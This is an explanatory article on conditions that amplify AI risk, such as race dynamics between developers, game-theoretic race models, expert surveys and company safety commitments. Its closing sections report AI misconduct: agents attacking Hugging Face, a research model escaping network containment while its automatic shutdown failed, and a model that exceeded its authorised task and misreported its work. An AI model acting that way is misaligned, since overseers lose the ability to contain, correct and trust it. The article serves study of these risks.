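# Risk amplifiers in AI: competition, unequal information, self-improving AI and mass adoption

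## What makes something a risk amplifier?

A risk amplifier is a condition that makes many kinds of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) more likely or more severe without causing harm by itself. Competition between AI companies is the usual example. It injures nobody directly, but a company in a hurry may test less and so release a system with any kind of fault that testing would have caught. Researchers call this pressure to hurry race dynamics. Three other conditions can work in a similar way: information asymmetry, where one party knows things about an AI system that another party needs to know but doesn't; AI research automation, the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI systems; and voluntary adoption, where AI spreads because people and organisations freely choose to use it, expecting to benefit.

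### Where the harm itself comes from

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. A program adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well on a huge body of examples. *Risk Amplifiers*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), contrasts this with building an aircraft, which engineers assemble from parts they have already tested. Nobody can tell from the weights how a model will behave in every situation, so developers discover many faults only through testing or after release.

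Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some developers publish a model's weights ("open weights"), which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Others keep the weights and sell access. Either way, a developer's own staff usually use a model before customers do, and this internal deployment sometimes goes on without any public release. More and more models also work as agents, which take actions over many steps with the tools and permissions that someone has given them. CeSIA describes the basic process as a loop in which a person sets an objective and the system breaks it into smaller steps and works through them.

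Harm from AI can have several sources. A person can misuse a system that works well, for instance to write malware or design a pathogen. Or the system can pursue something its designers and users never wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and a system is misaligned when that work has failed.

Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm or an AI pursuing the wrong goal of its own accord. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe how OpenAI researchers training the early language model GPT-2 accidentally flipped a sign in the formula that scored its output. Training then pushed the model towards the most offensive text it could produce, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. Social systems can also fail without any single program being clearly to blame. Grey and Segerie partly attribute flash crashes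 in financial markets to trading firms adopting fast algorithms before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers.

### How the idea developed

For some years, analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that these categories miss some risks. A summary by GovAI, a research centre that Dafoe founded, gives the example of AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If a country builds an excellent system for tracking missile submarines, a rival may fear losing its deterrent and behave more dangerously, even though the system works as intended and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural" perspective, which focuses on the setting in which people build and use a technology: whether the technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes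 competition look winner-take-all.

Structural risk is a broader idea than amplification. A changed setting amplifies risk when it makes some other danger more likely, as when competition leads a company to skip a safety test. Structural risk also includes cases like the submarine one, where the changed setting is itself the danger.

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed a way to think about the size of such an effect from public health. Researchers who study the world's burden of disease count illness by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking raises the rate of several diseases without being one itself. Ord applied this idea to existential risks, which are threats to humanity's entire long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The EA Forum's *Existential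 risk factor* entry defines an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it.

Ord's leading example was war between great powers. He put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and guessed that removing the prospect of great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or more than one percentage point. If so, great-power war would contribute more risk than all natural threats combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. These are one philosopher's estimates and aren't reliable. His method, which measures a factor by how much total risk would fall without it, is more useful than the numbers.

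People can disagree even about whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Ord listed global economic stagnation among the stressors that raise existential risk, but at least one critic has replied that some kinds of stagnation might lower it.

Grey and Segerie brought the idea into AI teaching under the name "risk amplifiers" in a chapter of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook. The chapter separates three causes of harm (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) from five amplifiers: race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. They wanted a separate category because a single amplifier can worsen all three kinds of risk. Racing, for example, can put powerful capabilities within reach of criminals before security is ready, shorten the time for alignment research, and embed AI in infrastructure before institutions adapt.

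Their list only partly matches the four conditions named at the start. Race dynamics appears in both. The *Atlas* has no heading for information asymmetry, but the topic comes up throughout the discussion of indifference, where a company learns from its own research that a product does harm and denies it in public. Grey and Segerie place self-improving AI under misalignment, as a cause of harm. CeSIA's earlier version of the chapter counted mass adoption as an amplifier, under the name "deployment scale", along with the black-box nature of AI models. The 2025 version discusses people's growing dependence on AI under systemic risks. Grey and Segerie also call accidents an amplifier, but by the definition used above they are a source of harm.

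Deciding what counts as a risk amplifier is partly a matter of taste, but it is also difficult because "amplifier" describes a role, and a condition that plays that role may also be a source of harm itself. Automating AI research could directly produce a system that nobody can control, and it could also leave people less time to check every other system. Adoption can hurt a person who comes to depend on a chatbot, and it can also give any future fault more places to do damage.

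### A simple formula

A rough formula makes the role easier to see:

yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ N × f × m × s

Here N is the number of high-stakes AI deployments in a year, meaning those in which a failure could hurt a great many people, such as an agent that controls part of a power grid. f is the chance that any one of them contains a dangerous fault, which can be a bug, a misaligned goal or a weakness that a malicious user could exploit. m is the chance that safeguards miss the fault, and s is the chance that a missed fault spreads beyond control.

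Take some invented numbers. With 1,000 deployments and a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in each, there are 10 dangerous faults a year. If safeguards miss 1% of them, one slips through every ten years on average. If 0.1% of those spread out of hand, the yearly chance of catastrophe is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Held steady for a century, that adds up to about 1%.

No amplifier appears in the formula as a term of its own. An amplifier changes the terms that are already there. If haste raised the share of faults that safeguards miss from 1% to 2%, the yearly chance would double to 1 in 5,000, and it would double for bugs, misaligned goals and exploitable weaknesses alike. The four conditions could push on different terms:

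| Condition | Terms it could raise | How |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to deploy fast | N, f, m | More releases each year, with less time to find faults and build safeguards |
| Information asymmetry | m, s | Regulators and customers cannot look for a fault they have no reason to suspect, and they respond late |
| AI research automation | f, m, s | New systems arrive faster than people can study them, and more capable systems may be harder to contain |
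| Voluntary adoption | N, s | More high-stakes uses, more connections between systems, and a higher cost to switching them off |

These are possibilities, and we still need evidence to determine how strong each one is. The same conditions can also lower a term. For example, AI tools that are good at finding software bugs would lower m. When several terms rise together, their effects multiply.

The formula has limits. The product is the expected number of catastrophes in a year, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe only when it is small. Multiplying the terms also assumes that faults in different deployments are independent, which is false if a thousand deployments run on the same model. The formula fits slow social failures poorly, because a gradual loss of human skill has no single fault for a safeguard to catch. Nobody has good measurements of f, m or s for high-stakes AI,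 so the formula can help keep track of arguments but cannot produce a forecast.

### What experts think, and what they mean by "catastrophic"

Catastrophic harm generally means harm to very large numbers of people or to the basic working of society, whether or not recovery is possible. Researchers set very different thresholds for it. Grey and Segerie use the word "catastrophic" only for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

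The financial threshold is even lower in practice. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall.

That consultation aimed to rank AI risks by expert judgement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The 24 risks came from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which distilled them from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier documents. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among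 five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The chance of a catastrophic outcome from competitive dynamics was somewhat lower, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

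The experts then rated the same risks on the assumption that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. For competitive dynamics, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall, and their design cannot separate that effect from real optimism about solutions, so the drop doesn't show that racing is unusually easy to fix. One expert did argue that simple measures could reduce racing, such as a mutual insurance company through which developers would police each other. But the study did not specify the mitigations, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies.

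A mean rating depends a good deal on who gives it. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed knowledge of competitive dynamics, and people who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do. All 272 could name up to three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The experts specialize in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of that gap may come from different definitions, since one tournament counted only events that kill around 800 million people.

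So the percentages summarize what a concerned and well-informed group believes, and are a poor guide to how often catastrophes will happen. They are better evidence that people who study racing consider it as serious as the most feared direct uses of AI.

Rating an amplifier alongside harms also risks counting the same harm twice. Slattery and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". Any deaths would come from those systems, which already have their own entries in the list. One expert, commenting on competitive dynamics, cited the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, reasoning that competition pushes companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. Another expert could reasonably have counted the same death under unsafe use of AI. Saeri and colleagues therefore caution against combining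 the 24 probabilities into a chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. They also did not ask how far the other 23 ratings would fall if the race stopped, which is the figure Ord's method requires.

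## Why would competing developers cut safety they all want?

Competition can leave developers with less safety than any of them wants, even though a developer that causes a disaster usually suffers from it too. One explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each developer accepts some extra risk for a better chance of beating its rivals, and when they all do this, they all become less safe without any of them gaining an advantage. The strength of this effect depends heavily on assumptions about the prize, the rivals and what they know about each other.

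### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. The losers never finish, so their safety levels don't matter.

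A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε.

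- The benefit is a better chance of winning, which rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win lifts the team's expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The benefit is therefore ε × se/µ.
- The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n.

Trimming pays as long as the benefit is larger than the cost. The benefit shrinks as s falls, and the two are equal when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

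s = µ / (n × e)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Four teams each choose s = 1/4, and the risk is 75%. Extra teams raise the risk because the benefit of trimming safety stays the same, while a team with a one-in-four chance of winning has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

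Both teams in the two-team race would prefer that both choose complete safety. Each would then win half the time with an AI that always worked, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with only 0.25 in equilibrium. But complete safety doesn't last, because either team can gain by cutting its own safety slightly. If it goes from 1 to 0.99 while its rival stays at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.505.

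Under the same formula, halving the enmity in the two-team race raises s to 1, which removes the temptation to skip precautions and therefore the risk. A larger µ has the same effect, because differences in ability then matter more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose every team knows every capability. The leader, ahead of the second team by Δ, has to choose a safety level that won't tempt that team into overtaking. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The temptation disappears when s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), so the highest safety the leader can afford is

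s = Δ / e

again with a ceiling of 1. Close races are the dangerous ones. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so with two teams and e = 1 the leader's safety averages one third. The average risk is two thirds, compared with one half when nobody knew anything.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out a case in which each team knows only its own capability, x. Stronger teams can then afford more caution, and s = x / (en − e + 1). With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is again two thirds. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

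| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues called surprising. Going from private to public knowledge can lower the risk when enmity is low, but raises it when enmity is at its maximum and µ is above 1.

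These results assume that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-player version of the model. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably the higher score wins. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time at decisiveness 5 and about 88% at decisiveness 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins.

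Luck also changes the effect of information. Public knowledge makes rivals more cautious when they learn they are far apart and more reckless when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. In their main simulation, public knowledge became the riskier condition only above a decisiveness of about 6. Total ignorance was still never riskier than private knowledge.

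Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and President Eisenhower revived a satellite project he had not prioritized. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it. The missile case also shows a fast build-up more clearly than it shows neglected precautions.

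### Laggards, extra rivals and speed

In the public-information version of Armstrong's model, a wide gap is safe because the leader can take precautions and still win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, each of two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard with no real chance gives up, but one that is hostile and fairly capable may gamble on deploying early, since that is its best hope of winning. If it catches up, it can wait without giving up its chance to win, and the shared risk falls.

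Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase risk. Suppose two states hold back their most powerful weapon because it is too likely to malfunction. A modest safety improvement may lead them to use it, and the total risk can go up even though the weapon is safer, an effect called risk compensation. This is mainly a danger when rivals are still holding back, because if they already deploy their most dangerous systems, making those systems safer reduces the risk. In their model, enmity was the only factor that never reduced risk.

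The incentive to cut safety also depends on who can cause a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumed that every developer ends up with a product and that the loosest safeguards anywhere set the risk for everyone. A developer that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore gives up strength without making anybody safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same safety level, which depends only on the preferences of the developer that most wants to win.

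In Polborn's worked example, the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is about 7% if a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time, and about 42% if it wins 95% of the time. With four developers instead of two, the chances fall to about 5% and 35%. These figures are for the least risky equilibria. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also always an equilibrium, because a single careful developer can't reduce the danger.

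Extra rivals increase the risk in Armstrong's basic model and reduce it in Polborn's. In Armstrong's model, a team risks less by trimming safety when it has more rivals, because its AI is less likely to be the one that gets built. In Polborn's, a catastrophe kills every developer whoever wins, so extra rivals hardly change what a developer risks by trimming safety, but they make a small edge less likely to beat the whole field. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, but if Polborn's assumptions are closer to the truth, merging four developers into two would increase the risk.

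Developers also choose how fast to go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to lead the market, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

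Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then tuned the strength of the contest until racing labs moved that fast. The model therefore cannot show that real labs race this hard, but it can show which motives would make them do so. In the model, impatience for profits and indifference to the danger a lab imposes on its rivals together supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so fear of losing the prize has to supply the rest. The contest's share of the added catastrophe risk depends on whether the contest is removed first or last. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

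Gan also found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. But if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

This is consistent with Armstrong's result on information, because Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead a rival is, whereas Gan's labs receive the discoveries themselves. Real publication would have a weaker effect, since it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign competitors. A more limited exchange may also help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Under some conditions, each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest.

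### When would regulation help?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that whether competition produces too little safety, and so whether stricter rules would help, depends on the risk and on how far away the prize is. In their model, a team that skips precautions works v times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most.

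Take a race in which the prize is large and near. If everyone skips precautions, they collect their winnings v times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better with safety when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

That doesn't mean they will choose it. A reckless team takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it, on average, from another reckless one. When Han and colleagues counted both kinds of encounter, they found that safe behaviour spreads by itself only if

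p > 1 − 1/(3v)

Between these two values, teams would all gain if everyone took precautions, but they drift toward skipping them. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this zone covers setback risks from about 33% to about 78%. Above 78%, the risk alone keeps teams careful, so a safety rule changes nothing. Below 33%, teams are better off taking the risk, and a rule would leave them worse off. The zone gets wider as more teams compete.

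When the prize is far away, the income teams earn before reaching it matters more. Han and colleagues found that teams can then become too cautious, in which case a regulator might do better by monitoring them less.

The 33% boundary would be a poor guide to catastrophic harm. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which racers share the damage from a setback, and the results for a near prize stayed the same. But the model measures welfare as the racers' average payoff, which leaves out people an AI disaster would hurt but who have no share in the prize. If they were counted, rules could be worthwhile at far lower levels of risk. Gan's common rule has a similar limitation, since it maximises what the labs get and ignores customers and the wider public.

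### Do people behave like the models?

There is little direct evidence on this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which AI language models play the same game, gives the payoffs as 2.4 for an unsafe move against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for a safe move. However, unsafe development carried a growing chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

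Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general taste for risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. Further analysis showed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival did. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

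This fits the idea that racing spreads from one competitor to another, but it is early evidence. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed. The effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen unsafe development without one. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a company's decision involves managers, lawyers and investors and can hurt people outside the company.

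### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by testing their drugs less and less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the most plausible reason was that drug makers bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Regulators, courts, industry standards and customers all penalize dangerous products, and together they raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. In Armstrong's terms, these forces change the score. A company that skips a required trial doesn't get its drug to patients sooner, because the regulator won't approve it.

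Some of the same forces act on AI developers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out that safety can be part of what customers buy. A bank will pay more for a reliable system, and a developer with a record of failures can lose sales and face lawsuits. The race models leave this out because they treat every precaution as a handicap. The trade-off they assume applies best to the kinds of safety that customers can't see or won't pay for.

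Askell and colleagues concluded that the usual incentives to make products safe exist in AI but seem weaker than in other industries. Customers can notice that a chatbot makes up answers, but they have little reason to check whether it would help a stranger design a pathogen. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues also noted that even developers and regulators have trouble measuring how dangerous a system is. Liability is weak against the largest disasters because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Companies may move abroad if a national regulator acts alone.

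The comparison with medicine is an argument about incentives that nobody has tested by changing one of the forces and watching what drug makers do. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that some other factor might explain the difference and might apply equally to AI. But the comparison shows that safety doesn't have to collapse when developers compete for a valuable first place.

### Is AI development really a race?

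Armstrong's model assumes a race with one finish line and one winner. AI companies might be in a perpetual race, in which the lead is valuable but no single system ends the contest. A company would still have a reason to hurry if a rival was close behind. With a large lead, it would gain less by trading safety for speed and could use some of its lead to be more careful. But Stafford and colleagues found that a leader sometimes takes greater risks to finish before a reckless rival behind it causes a disaster.

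Being first may also be worth less than developers think. Askell and colleagues noted that a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some business researchers argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, the incentive to cut safety is weak.

The argument that the AI race has a real finish line depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves. If one system suddenly put its owner the equivalent of many years ahead, the owner might be able to undermine its competitors before they caught up, and customers and courts would react too late to punish carelessness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from a race of this kind, presumably between the United States and China, for AI far more capable than people. It argues that the race would leave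 less time for alignment research, and that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously notes that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change the outcome, so the effect of competition has to be established for each setting.

Developers may behave as if they are in a race even when they are not, because their choices depend on what they believe about their rivals. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They continued, partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project continued to involve unnecessary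 risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so fear of a rival cannot have been the only reason for them.

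## Have AI companies traded safety for speed?

AI companies have sometimes traded safety for speed, but they have also slowed down for safety. Since 2025, frontier developers have shortened tests, published safety documents late and withdrawn a promise to pause, sometimes citing competition as one of the reasons. In 2026, however, OpenAI twice interrupted its most advanced training and cancelled a release after poor test results. Race models predict constant pressure to reduce safety. Companies seem to feel this pressure but sometimes resist it, most visibly after something has gone wrong.

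### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Staff and outside testers said they had days to examine a new model, down from months in the past, and blamed pressure to release quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests mostly find the kinds of fault their designers thought to look for.

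Developers normally publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing the safety tests and their results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. The companies may have tested both models before release, since results can be written up afterwards, but people were using the models before anyone outside could check the companies' work.

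The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. A new clause allows the company to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements but isn't evidence that it has done so. As in Polborn's model, one company's standards now depend partly on those of its least careful rival.

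### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has named competition more openly than any other company as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on "if-then" rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic had written that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as PC Gamer recalled in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

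The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved protection against the theft of model weights by hostile states into the second category. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now it starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals do the same or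 if it has a clear lead.

One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Rapid development can therefore weaken safety even when nobody skips a test, because the results apply to older models.

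Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and come to put competitiveness first. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

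Outsiders disagreed about how bad this was. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company probably wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. These reports also cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risk.

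Even so, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments because it is costly, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. At least 11 other companies have frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some might now weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

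### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled model

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes one case, in which the company gave some staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that tests before internal deployment had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

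A larger interruption followed in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework.

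OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reported that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Before the attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

The next pause began on 20 September. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported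 in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI lost 11 days to this pause and abandoned one training run, which it planned to start afresh. Sales continued, with ChatGPT and the service for outside developers running as normal, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They had a reason to emphasize that cost, since they were arguing for rules that would bind their rivals too.

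During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it truthfully reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back with the user. The model had also become more persistent, which makes an agent more useful and more likely to push past a limit.

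OpenAI launched three models in September, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next flagship by a month or two at most, though the lost work may have cost much more than the delay.

Even a short delay is evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI's own tests had found the fault, and the company could have released the model anyway and hoped nobody else would notice. In November it also acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence of safety slows its releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

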